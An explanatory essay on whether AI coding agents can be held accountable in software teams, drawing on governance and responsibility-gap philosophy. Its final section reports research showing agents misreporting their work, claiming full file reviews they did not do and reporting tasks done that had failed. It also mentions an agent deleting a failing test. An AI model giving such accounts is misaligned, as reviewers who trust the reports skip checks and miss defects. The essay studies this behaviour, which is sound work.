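# Accountability of AI models in delegated software engineering roles

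## What accountability means in a software team

Accountability in software engineering means that the people who build and run a program explain their work to others, defend it under questioning, and face consequences if they did it badly. Software teams now use coding agents to write, review and release changes and to respond when a running system fails, all of which human engineers used to answer for. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read files, run commands and change software by itself. These agents have unsettled accountability because an agent may do the work well and still be unable to answer for it.

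### The path of a change

Software teams keep their shared code in a repository, which stores every version of every file, and they update the code one change at a time. Suppose an online shop wants its program to retry card payments that fail because of a network error. A carelessly written change could charge customers twice.

The work starts with a task, usually a written ticket. Whoever assigns it, often a team lead or product manager, is accountable for choosing the task and for making its dangers clear in the ticket. An engineer then writes the code and its tests in a separate copy of the code and opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it enters the shared code. The engineer is accountable for the change. In *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering*, Alami and Ernst (2024) interviewed twelve engineers in eight countries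 about what they owed their employers. The engineers named software that meets business needs, code that colleagues can read and extend, security, and delivery on time.

Next, another engineer reads the pull request and either approves it or asks for changes, so normally nobody can change the shared code without someone else's approval. Google's published description of its process divides this approval into three parts. A fellow engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that others can understand it, an owner of that part of the code base confirms that the change belongs there, and an engineer with a company qualification in the programming language confirms that the style is appropriate and consistent. One reviewer often covers all three. An author who owns the code and holds the qualification needs only a colleague's confirmation that the code is correct and clear,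 while an intern also needs an owner's approval.

After a change is approved, it is merged, or accepted into the shared code. At Google, the engineer who wrote the change merges it once every reviewer comment has been answered. A release later carries the merged code to customers, and from then on the on-call engineer is accountable for keeping the system running. According to Google's *Being On-Call*, this engineer may vet releases and must be ready to work on the live system within minutes of an alert, typically five for services that customers use directly and thirty for less urgent ones. The limits are short because a service that has to be available 99.99 per cent of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes in a quarter, so taking twenty minutes to respond to a single outage would miss the target.

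If the retry code starts charging people twice at night, the on-call engineer has to stop it, whoever wrote it, and call in others where needed. According to Google's *On-Call*, a person holds this role because most of the company's reliability teams have not automated all their operational tasks, so escalations need a human contact. That reason would weaken as automation improves, but there is a second reason that would not obviously weaken with it, which is that somebody should have to explain the outage afterwards.

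### An actor and a forum

Governance researchers commonly use the definition of accountability from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union. Bovens treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a court, an auditor or a group of professional peers. In the payments team, the reviewer is a forum for the author, and so is the manager who writes the author's yearly appraisal.

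Bovens deliberately defined accountability narrowly, and two of his exclusions are important for AI agents. He excluded transparency because open records do not guarantee that anyone in particular examines them. He also held that control is broader than accountability, since orders, rules and incentives can direct conduct without anyone having to explain it. A software team can therefore have transparency, through a complete log of an agent's commands, and control, through a setting that stops the agent from deleting files, even if no one has justified the agent's change.

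Scholars disagree about whether accountability must include consequences. Some would accept reporting, justification and debate as enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of consequences, because he thinks an actor who faces none is only supplying information. The consequences can be informal, such as a damaged reputation, and they can be rewards. He also counts a forum's power to block or amend the actor's decision. Under this broad definition, an agent faces a consequence every time a reviewer rejects its pull request.

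Much of the effect of consequences comes before they are imposed. Bovens notes that actors expect a bad evaluation and adjust in advance, and the engineers whom Alami and Ernst interviewed described doing this. Some were thinking of bonuses and promotions. Others described a performance improvement plan that ends in dismissal if the engineer does not improve. One followed good practice to avoid disappointing a colleague at review. Twelve self-reports cannot establish that any of this produces better code, but they do show that the engineers think about the people who will judge their code while they are still writing it. A rejected pull request puts no such pressure on an agent unless the prospect of rejection affects what the agent does.

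Accountability among engineers also runs in both directions. For *Accountability in Code Review* (2025), Alami, Jensen and Ernst interviewed sixteen engineers and then ran four focus groups of five or six people. Each group spent an hour reviewing code among themselves and an hour reviewing it with a language model. When peers reviewed the code, accountability for its quality spread from the author to the group, because the reviewers took some of it on. This sharing broke down when the model was the reviewer, and the researchers concluded that "one cannot be accountable to an LLM". *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) reports that engineers still felt accountable in the model's reviews, but to their own professional standards and no longer to their peers. The focus groups covered the model only as the forum, not as the actor, which is the role of a coding agent that writes the change.

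Even among people, a forum can struggle to find the right actor. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands: so many people are involved in a decision that an outsider cannot tell who contributed what. The double charge could easily have arisen this way, from a ticket that omitted the danger, an author who missed a case and a reviewer who skimmed the tests. A forum can then hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member it picks, or each person in proportion to their contribution. Bovens considers the last option morally far more adequate than blaming the person at the top or any member at random, but it requires good evidence about who did what.

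*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) sets out what such evidence would consist of when a coding agent is one of the contributors. It divides the path from task assignment to deployment into nine events. For each event, Farrag and Saber ask who had the authority to act, who acted and under which recorded identity, who had to check, who bears the consequences under the provider's terms, and what record survives. These questions cover only the actor's side of accountability. A repository can show that somebody approved the retry code, but not whether a forum ever asked that person to explain the approval.

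### Causing, having a role, answering and being liable

The word "responsible" has several meanings that are easily confused. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished them with a story, retold in the encyclopedia article *Responsibility*, about a sea captain who lost his ship. When the captain said the winter storms were responsible, he meant only that they caused the loss. He was responsible in a different sense because of the duties of his post. Courts then held him responsible, in the sense of liable, for his negligence and for the loss of life and property. Hart also distinguished capacity, which is roughly the ability to understand and control what one does.

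Answering should be included with these relations. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses "answerability" for the step in which an actor gives its reasons to a forum, before any debate or sanction. The payments team shows that each relation can apply to a different person or thing. The faulty code caused the double charges, the on-call engineer had the job of stopping them, and the code's author has to explain how the fault got in. The company refunds the customers, and the engineers normally pay nothing.

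Software teams sometimes deliberately separate explaining a failure from being punished for it. Google requires its reliability teams to write a postmortem, a review of what went wrong and how to prevent a repeat, after every significant incident. The postmortem includes a full timeline and focuses on events without blaming individuals, presumably because frightened people give worse accounts. An AI agent that could give a truthful and useful account would therefore have some value to such a team even if nobody could punish it.

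An AI agent can cause harm, since that requires no intent, and a team can assign it a role with a line of configuration. Evidence can partly settle whether it can answer for its actions, while the law determines whether it can be liable. It is a philosophical question whether an agent has the capacities that blame presupposes. Some writers on that question fear a "responsibility gap", in which neither a human nor the machine can appropriately be blamed for a harm.

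### How a coding agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it, the harness, turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, the permissions in force, the working directory and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to run the test suite. If it requests the tests, the harness runs them, adds the results to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message with no tool request. That message, typically a sentence or two on what the agent did, ends the turn, and the basic loop does not compare it with the record of tool calls.

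The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task nearly fills the window, the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter version. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for a rival agent, warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may then disappear. If an engineer typed "never charge a customer twice" at the start of a long session, the agent might no longer have that instruction. Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the harness loads every time.

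Each new session begins with an empty conversation, and only what is saved in files carries over: the code, the team's instructions, and the agent's earlier notes, of which the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. Claude Code also stores a transcript of each session on the user's machine, from which the user can reopen the session. If a colleague asks three weeks later why the retry limit is five, a human author would remember something, however imperfectly. An agent in a reopened session can draw on the earlier exchange or a summary of it, while an agent in a fresh session has the code and perhaps a note.

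This construction makes it less clear who the actor is. Bovens's definition needs an actor that a forum can address, and a human engineer clearly is one. With an AI model, the same model serves many customers at once, the team configures the harness, and the session that wrote the code may have ended. Some mistakes are also harder to reverse than others. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can restore it, but Anthropic states that actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments have no such checkpoint. For those actions, the user's protection is the permission settings.

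GitHub, a platform where teams store code and review pull requests, counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an agent's draft, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That was roughly six times the March number, and it raised the agents' share of all pull requests from 17 per cent to more than 40 per cent. The figures imply that the total number of pull requests grew to about two and a half times its March level, so the agents' drafts largely added to human work rather than replacing it. The count does not show how many of these drafts teams merged.

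The developer's role has changed along with the volume of code. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes developers who accept code after watching how it behaves, without reading it line by line. They state what they want, supply context and judge the result. In Bovens's terms, they have moved from the role of actor towards that of forum, though colleagues and customers may still regard them as the actor.

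### A higher bar than correct code

Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, propose four conditions that an agent must meet before anyone should call it a software engineer:

1. It handles a range of work beyond coding, such as requirements, design, testing, operations and ethics, where the problem keeps changing and information is incomplete.
2. It plans and uses tools, and does so for more than code.
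3. It collaborates with people, which includes coordination, feedback and negotiation.
4. It respects human values and constraints, justifies its decisions, and supports accountability and oversight.

Aleti and colleagues intend this definition as "a higher bar" than autonomous coding, and they base it on studies of professional practice in which engineers spend much of their day on activities other than writing code. In the payments example, an agent might write a flawless retry function from a perfect ticket and still fall well short of the definition. The team's actual ticket omits the danger of double charging. An engineer who meets the definition would notice the omission, raise it with whoever assigned the task, and be able to explain later why the code works as it does.

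The conditions are a proposal in a vision paper, and no agent has been tested against them. They are weaker than Bovens's definition in that none of them requires the agent itself to face consequences. An agent can "support" accountability by keeping good records while only a human answers for the work. The conditions also don't require the agent to learn from its mistakes, which most teams would expect of a junior engineer within months.

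The remaining questions are whether coding agents give true accounts of their work and whether the reasons they offer are the ones that produced the code. It is also unclear whether anything that happens to an agent can count as a consequence for it, whether making an error makes the agent less likely to repeat it, and whether colleagues can depend on the agent in shared work. The answers will matter more for some tasks than for others. If an agent misaligns a column in an internal report, someone fixes it the next morning and no one needs much of an explanation. The retry code, however, moves customers' money, and restoring the old file after an error does not refund them.

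## Can a model be held responsible?

Many people answer this question with a photograph of a slide, supposedly from 1979 IBM training material. According to the slide, "A computer can never be held accountable", and therefore must never make a management decision.

The evidence for the slide's origin is largely one person's word. Willison (2025, *A computer can never be held accountable*) believes that the picture first appeared online in a February 2017 Twitter post, whose author said it came from internal IBM training. A flood destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times and could not find the presentation, but this is weak evidence against the slide because branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive. The slide may well be genuine, but the evidence doesn't support citing it as IBM policy.

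The reasoning on it is also incomplete. The second line follows from the first only if whoever makes a decision must also answer for it, and organisations routinely separate the two. For example, a bank's fraud filter blocks cards, and a manager answers for the filter. So even if the first line is true, a coding agent might still make decisions that somebody else is accountable for.

### What a model could lose

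The slide gives no reason for its first line. The usual reason is that nothing bad can happen to a computer. Written out in full, this sanction argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A party is accountable only if others can impose consequences on it.
2. Something is a consequence for a party only if it leaves that party better or worse off.
3. Nothing that anyone does to a model leaves the model better or worse off.
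4. Therefore a model cannot be accountable.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

Sparrow (2007) defends a similar argument in *Killer Robots*, an article about autonomous weapons. He argues that holding someone morally responsible means treating them as a proper target of praise or blame, and therefore of reward or punishment. He then imagines trying to punish a robot by docking its wages, if it earned any, restraining it physically or through its programming, damaging it, or destroying it. He thinks none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. For its suffering to meet that standard, people would have to feel that they had seriously wronged the robot and owed it recompense if it turned out to be innocent. Hardly anyone would feel that way about a coding agent that had lost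 its database access by mistake, and the team would simply restore the access.

Sparrow doubts that a future machine could pass his test but doesn't rule it out. Premise 3 therefore depends on whether language models have experiences that can go well or badly for them. Nobody has established that they do, and a software team can hardly design its process around the possibility.

Premise 2 is easier to dispute. In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, a blog post about the IBM slide, Masley argues that social punishment is only a means to better behaviour, and a clumsy one, because many people behave just as badly afterwards. Engineers can constantly monitor a faulty program and then rewrite or replace it, though it would be monstrous to treat a person that way. On this view, a consequence is anything that improves later conduct, whether or not anyone feels it.

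Philosophers have a similar disagreement about people. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* distinguishes merit-based accounts of responsibility, which reserve blame for those who deserve it, from consequence-based accounts, which allow blame when it is likely to have the desired effect on the agent's actions and dispositions. Sparrow's argument is strongest on a merit-based account, while Masley's view is close to a consequence-based one.

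The payments team could take away the merge permission of an agent whose retry code had charged customers twice. That would prevent one kind of accident, but the agent would write the same code as before and the engineers would have the extra work of merging. The team could also switch to a rival model, which would cost the original provider some revenue. Retraining would come closest to what Masley has in mind because it changes the model's behaviour, but normally only the provider can retrain a commercial model, and one customer cannot order it to.

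All these measures come after the error, whereas human engineers adjust their behavior beforehand because they know they may be judged. A team could try to reproduce this by writing a threat of replacement into the agent's instructions, and the agent might behave differently. But any effect would come from the text itself, and would be the same whether or not anyone meant to carry out the threat.

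Masley is right that people can correct a program, often more reliably than they can correct a colleague. But this is closer to what Bovens calls control, since nobody has to justify anything. In Masley's main example, a self-driving car is covered in its operator's branding, so even minor bad press can cost the operator a lot of money. Since the company is the one with something to lose, the example supports holding companies accountable more than holding cars accountable.

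### The responsibility gap

If the model cannot bear responsibility, the people who built or used it could be held responsible instead. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that this can be unjust. He starts from the rule people apply to ordinary machines, which is that responsibility follows control. Operating instructions, written or understood, transfer control to the user by specifying what the device will do. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is therefore responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody has enough control to be responsible. When a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost.

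This rule fails for machines that learn. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so she misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The building's operator did nothing wrong. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the elevator will eventually minimise overall waiting times, but it could not have predicted this particular wait. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so the error is not a defect. Matthias calls cases like this "responsibility gaps", because nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to assume responsibility for them.

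Coding agents fit his description only in part. The elevator learns while people are using it, whereas the model inside a coding agent usually stays the same until the provider replaces it. Other parts of his argument do apply. Nobody can directly read and correct the knowledge in a neural network, so its makers have to infer what it contains by testing it. The agent's behaviour also depends on what it reads in the team's files, which the provider has never seen.

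The larger difference is that an engineer can read the retry code in a pull request before any customer pays through it, whereas nobody can inspect an elevator's next move before it happens. Matthias was concerned with machines that people cannot supervise, either in principle or for economic reasons. If the team merges the code unread, someone chose not to review it. A responsibility gap is more plausible when an agent acts directly on a live system, or when it produces changes faster than anyone could understand them.

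Sparrow raises the same problem with a case in which an autonomous aircraft, without malfunctioning, knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the buyer that this could happen, which makes them harder to blame. If the aircraft really chooses its own targets, blaming them is also like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as officers do when they order artillery fire, but the more the weapon chooses for itself, the less the officer controls the result. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to be responsible for what they do.

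Sparrow concludes that armies should not use these weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death. His conclusion does not apply to most software, since no comparable principle forbids a team from releasing a program whose failures might be nobody's fault. Two of his other observations do apply. First, a rule that makes the officer responsible ensures there is someone to blame, but it sometimes punishes a person for something they could not control. Second, a fighter pilot may use a computer that turns radar data into icons marking friend and foe. The pilot makes the final decision but relies on the computer's earlier ones. A reviewer who approves a change after reading the agent's summary of it is in much the same position.

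### Whether the gap exists

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that any such gap exists. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* describes his argument as a dilemma. If a human is responsible for a harm, there is no gap. If no human is, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame either, then no one is to blame and it is a mistake to demand a culprit.

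The second half of the dilemma is hard to dispute for real accidents, and Matthias accepts it for the Mars vehicle. It is less convincing for a coding agent, because somebody chose to give the agent the work. Critics of Matthias often argue that people who deploy an unpredictable system know it is unpredictable and could have used something else. Even if nobody on the payments team foresaw this particular double charge, any of them could have foreseen that an agent would sometimes get payments wrong.

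For most software work today this seems a good reply, since teams can have an engineer read the change instead. It becomes weaker as agents improve. If an agent made far fewer payment errors than the engineers did, refusing to use it would be the careless choice, and the team could hardly be blamed for the few errors that remained. Those errors would be like the loss of the Mars vehicle, and Tigard's answer would be right that the company should refund the customers and stop looking for a culprit.

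In practice, people look for someone to blame and do not always choose the right culprit. Responsibility for software was hard to assign long before coding agents. Many people contribute to a program, developers treat some bugs as inevitable, users blame "the computer", and vendors disclaim liability for the software they sell. Coding agents make this problem of many hands worse, because the contributors now include whoever trained the model, built the harness and wrote the standing instructions.

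Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology's reputation. The title compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which happened in the same year as the IBM slide. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

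Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the coverage concentrated on them and neglected the designers of the control room and the managers who had ignored persistent trouble with clogged filters. She makes a similar argument about the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. She chose well-known accidents that illustrate the pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. Still, the concern applies to software teams. A reviewer who has to approve forty agent-written changes in a morning has little control over their quality, yet her name is on every approval. Farrag and Saber report finding the same structure in the published documentation for coding agents.

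### Vulnerability

Vallor and Vierkant (2024) argue in *Find the Gap* that limited knowledge and control do not set AI apart, because people's knowledge and control are limited too. Psychologists have reported that hunger, fatigue and cues people do not consciously notice can affect their choices, although many of these findings are contested. People also often give reasons for their actions that are not the real ones. Vallor and Vierkant imagine a doctor who misses a diagnosis and honestly cannot say why, but who is still clearly responsible.

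Vallor and Vierkant think an AI system lacks the doctor's vulnerability. A mistake can harm a patient's health, and her anger can in turn damage the doctor's confidence and reputation, and perhaps lose him his job. They think people become responsible through this exposure. They treat responsibility as a skill, like mountain biking, that people have to keep up through practice and through other people's reactions. For example, one engineer interviewed by Alami and Ernst followed good practice to avoid disappointing a colleague.

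This also answers Masley. Vallor and Vierkant agree that engineers can make a system behave better, but they attribute the improvement to the engineers' understanding of why the behaviour was bad. The system has only acquired a different tendency. They borrow a comparison with an asteroid, which people may one day be able to steer away from Earth without making it a responsible agent.

This distinction may seem to matter little in practice to a team that only wants correct payments. If retraining stops the double charges, the agent's lack of shame leaves customers no worse off. The distinction matters more when the instructions are incomplete, because an engineer who would hate to overcharge someone has a reason to look for dangers that the ticket does not mention. Training might make a model equally alert without any such feeling. Vallor and Vierkant offer no experiment on this, and their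 argument does not rule it out.

They also worry about the people around the system. In another example, a patient uploads her test results and receives an automated diagnosis, while a medical professional periodically checks only a sample of the results. The professional could feel responsible but never meets the patient. An engineer who watches a dashboard of agent-written changes is similarly unlikely to hear from the customer who paid twice.

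Their remedy depends on the fact that people can answer for things they did not do. Suppose someone borrows a friend's car, parks it safely and sees a passing driver scrape it. The borrower is not to blame but still owes the friend an explanation and some help with the police report. Similarly, an engineer who gave the retry task to an agent can owe customers an explanation and a remedy without having made the mistake.

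### Three kinds of responsibility

Some of these authors disagree less than they appear to, because they mean different things by "responsible". *Owning Decisions* distinguishes three senses, following the philosophers Gary Watson and David Shoemaker. An action is attributable to an agent if it expresses something about that agent. An agent is answerable if others can ask it for its reasons. An agent is accountable if others can fairly blame or sanction it, which usually requires that it knew what it was doing and had control. This use of "accountable" is narrower than Bovens's, which includes the duty to explain.

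Attributability is the easiest of the three for a model to meet. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue that some AI systems already meet it or soon will. They describe a taxi driver who cares only about profit and runs over a man lying in a dark lane because he infers that stopping would take time. Most people would call the driver ruthless. They compare him with a self-driving taxi that has the same goal, makes the same inference and does the same thing. On the theory they adopt, an agent lacks good will if it acts harmfully because it has no desire for what is right or good, and they argue that this is literally true of the taxi.

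A software version of this example might be an agent that deletes a failing test. If the agent did so because deletion was the quickest way to finish, the team could reasonably call it reckless and expect it to take similar shortcuts again. But the team would learn nothing about the agent from the deletion if it happened because someone had wrongly labelled the test obsolete.

A lawnmower has no desire for the good either, but nobody calls it ruthless when it runs over a hedgehog, so the theory needs the taxi to have real desires of its own, which is the disputed point. *Moral zombies* argues instead that algorithms are not moral agents, and ties moral agency to governing oneself and responding to reasons. Altehenger and colleagues concede that attributability does not imply that an agent deserves punishment or owes anyone a justification. Attributability can help a team decide how far to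 trust a model, but it does little for the customer.

Answerability is more uncertain. A coding agent will give reasons for its code whenever someone asks, but *Should Care Robots Answer?* sets a higher standard, which includes sincerity and an orientation towards moral standards. Experiments are needed to determine whether an agent's stated reasons are the ones that produced the code. People also invent reasons, so the standard cannot require that stated reasons always be the real ones.

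Explanations are also only one kind of answer. Vallor and Vierkant point out that a harmed person may care more about an apology, a remedy or a change of conduct. An agent can write the apology and the corrected code, but it cannot reliably promise to do better because its next session may have no record of the promise.

The sanction argument applies to accountability in the narrow sense, where it largely succeeds. People can restrict, correct or replace a model, but as far as anyone knows they cannot punish it for what it did.

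### The comparison with corporations

Societies already hold corporations responsible, although they are not human. A corporation can own property, break a contract and pay a fine. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI systems resemble corporations in the relevant respects. He calls something an intentional agent if it represents how things are, represents how it would like them to be, and can act on the two together. Economists cannot explain what firms do without treating them as intentional agents, which List takes as a provisional reason to think that firms really are agents. Much the same argument applies to a coding agent. It keeps track of the state of the code, pursues a goal such as passing the tests, and runs commands to achieve it. Engineers predict its behaviour by assuming that it does these things.

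Intentional agency is not enough for responsibility, as List acknowledges. A cat has beliefs and goals, but a moral agent must also be able to reason about what it ought to do. List tentatively concludes that some AI systems could qualify as moral agents. He proposes that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents, or some arrangement transfers liability to another party, or both. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that requiring moral agency is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. He adds that liability transfers can plausibly fill the gap only by applying norms of group responsibility that are already justified on other grounds.

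Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reject the corporate model of responsibility for AI altogether. Unlike a corporation, an AI model has no members and no bank account, a difference that matters a great deal to a software team. When a payments company answers for double charges, an employee writes to the customers, the company pays the refunds from its own bank account, and some of its managers worry about their jobs.

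The comparison is therefore more useful as a reason to hold the company responsible. List (2019) argues in an earlier chapter, *Group Responsibility*, that an organised group can bear responsibility that does not reduce to that of its members. If he is right, the payments company could be responsible for the double charges even though no engineer did enough wrong to deserve blame, which would settle some cases of many hands. This solution may become less reliable as agents take over more jobs inside companies. *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, considers a hypothetical aircraft manufacturer in which some of the engineers, managers and quality inspectors are AI systems, and warns against assuming that such a company can be responsible in the way an all-human one can.

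### Which thing would be responsible

If the payments team still wants to hold "the agent" responsible, it would first have to decide what the phrase refers to. It could mean the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to a prompt. It could also mean the session that wrote the code, or the commercial product. If none of these can be held responsible, the team is left with a company, either the provider or its own employer.

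| Candidate | Its part in the double charge | What it can explain | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Generated the code from the prompt | Nothing about this task without the session's record | Nothing, as far as anyone knows |
| The session | Wrote the code and ran the tests | What it did, while the transcript survives | Nothing, and it may already be over |
| The named product | Supplied the model and the harness | Nothing except through the provider's staff | A reputation, which is worth money to the provider |
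| The provider | Trained the model | How it built the system, but little about the ticket | Money and customers |
| The team's own company | Assigned the task and released the code | Who approved the change and why | Money, customers and its employees' jobs |

The weights are a poor target because many customers share them. Retraining them over one company's double charges would change the model for every other customer, including those with no complaint. The weights were also only one cause of the failure, since they might have produced safe code if the ticket had included a warning about the danger or if the harness had kept an early instruction in the context window.

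A product name lasts longer than a session, so a record can build up under it. But a provider can change the weights and keep the name. A team that stopped trusting a product in the spring may be judging a different model by the autumn, and a good record may belong to a model that the provider has since withdrawn.

Vallor and Vierkant treat an autonomous system as including the people who develop, deploy, use and regulate it, so the system contains parties who can understand a moral complaint. But Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that no individual among these people has the standing to negotiate consequences for the whole system.

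A human engineer knows how they wrote the code, stands to lose if it is wrong, and will write the next change. With a coding agent, it is companies that can pay for the mistake and change how the work is done, and their employees may know very little about how the code was written. They have to rely on the session's transcript and the agent's own report to find out.

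## Do agents report their own work truthfully?

Few engineers read every tool call in a long session. Most rely on the work report, which is the agent's account of what it changed, checked and achieved. If the payments team's agent writes that it tested the retry code for double charges, a reviewer may decide not to run that test again. Another agent that resumes the work a week later may rely on the same claim.

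The harness records every command, so researchers can compare an agent's report with what the agent did. They have done this both on tasks they designed and on ordinary development work.

### Claiming to have read the files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a set of five reviewing tasks. An agent overclaims if its final response reports work that its own transcript shows it did not do. The definition applies regardless of whether the agent meant to mislead anyone or did the rest of its work well.

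Each task gives the agent a folder of files and asks for a one-page brief. In three tasks the files are code, and the agent audits the security of a billing service (100 files), reviews a cloud configuration (100 files), or decides whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). In the other two the files are text, and the agent checks 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off or turns 519 documents from a software team's backlog into a work plan. The prompt asks the agent to say how it scoped its review. Nothing is broken or missing, and each folder fits inside the context window of every commercial model in the study.

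Smyth and colleagues tested eight commercial models, each in its maker's own coding program, and four models with downloadable weights, which they ran in Claude Code. Every model attempted every task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs.

To measure coverage, a program searches the agent's tool output for lines that occur in only one file. A single such line marks the file as touched, so an agent gets credit for a thousand-line file even if it saw only one line of it in a search result. If any file remains untouched, a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the agent's report alongside the list of untouched files and gives one of three verdicts.

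| Verdict | What the agent did | Runs | Share of planted defects it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files touched (no judge needed) | Saw at least one line of every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Admission | Skipped files and disclosed it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Omission | Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Overclaim | Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 per cent of runs, and in 80.4 per cent of those runs the report misled the user by overclaiming or omission. The rate ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. In the most extreme example Smyth and colleagues print, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full.

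Omissions can be harder to spot. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but compiling a file does not show its contents to the model, and the agent had seen text from only 136 of the modules. Even if true but incomplete statements are not counted as misleading, agents made an explicit false claim in 52.8 per cent of the incomplete runs.

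The table's last column refers to defects that Smyth and colleagues planted in the files, such as code in the billing service that stored full card numbers and returned them to callers. Agents that overclaimed missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. The false claim itself probably did not cause the misses, since agents that admitted a gap missed even more, though many of those admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to find. Agents missed defects mainly because they had not read the relevant text. They reported a defect 83.2 per cent of the time when all the relevant lines had reached them, and 1.8 per cent otherwise.

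A false claim in an agent's report does harm by changing what the reader does next. In a security audit, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files, missed all four planted defects and reported that it had read the full source. A team that believed this report would have had no reason to look at the other 59 files. In a different run, by contrast, Claude Opus 5 told the user that the main gap in its review was 113 proofs it had not read, so the user could have had someone read them.

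The test is also lenient, because an agent can touch a file without reading all of it. In 17.8 per cent of the runs where the agent touched every file, it read less than half of the lines. Even reading a file in full doesn't guarantee a true report. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, in some runs the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified that it had checked the argument line by line.

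In a second experiment of 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are additional agent sessions that take on part of a task. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but raised the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report from 80.7 to 93.8 per cent. Even so, misleading reports fell from 46 to about 31 per cent of all runs because more reviews were complete. Delegation also adds a second report that somebody has to check. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety and capability document released with the model, which acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

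These percentages don't estimate how often agents overclaim in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the folders large and scattered the evidence across them, partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly against Claude Opus, which may have put that model at a disadvantage. The judge gave the same verdict all eight times in 91.1 per cent of cases. It could still be consistently wrong, but the 67.9 per cent figure doesn't depend on the judge.

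### Reports from real projects

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, give a better idea of ordinary use. They drew on SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions that developers agreed to log publicly, and compared 435 work reports with the records that preceded them. They called a claim unfaithful if it contradicted the record or went beyond what the record established. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24 per cent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

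In one case, a user's program failed because some database tables did not exist. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables at start-up, and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before anything tries to use them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent examined the routine only after the user objected. The routine discarded every block of database commands because each block began with a comment, so it ran without creating any tables.

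This differs from claiming to have read 240 proofs, because the agent did make the edit and had probably described it accurately. The false part was an inference about the edit's effect, which the agent could have tested by starting the server or listing the database's tables. An engineer who checked the report against the list of edits would have found no discrepancy.

Yang and colleagues examined 339 claims that agents had conceded or corrected after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3 per cent overstated the success of the task. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had used the wrong repository, so the user's pull request had not changed.

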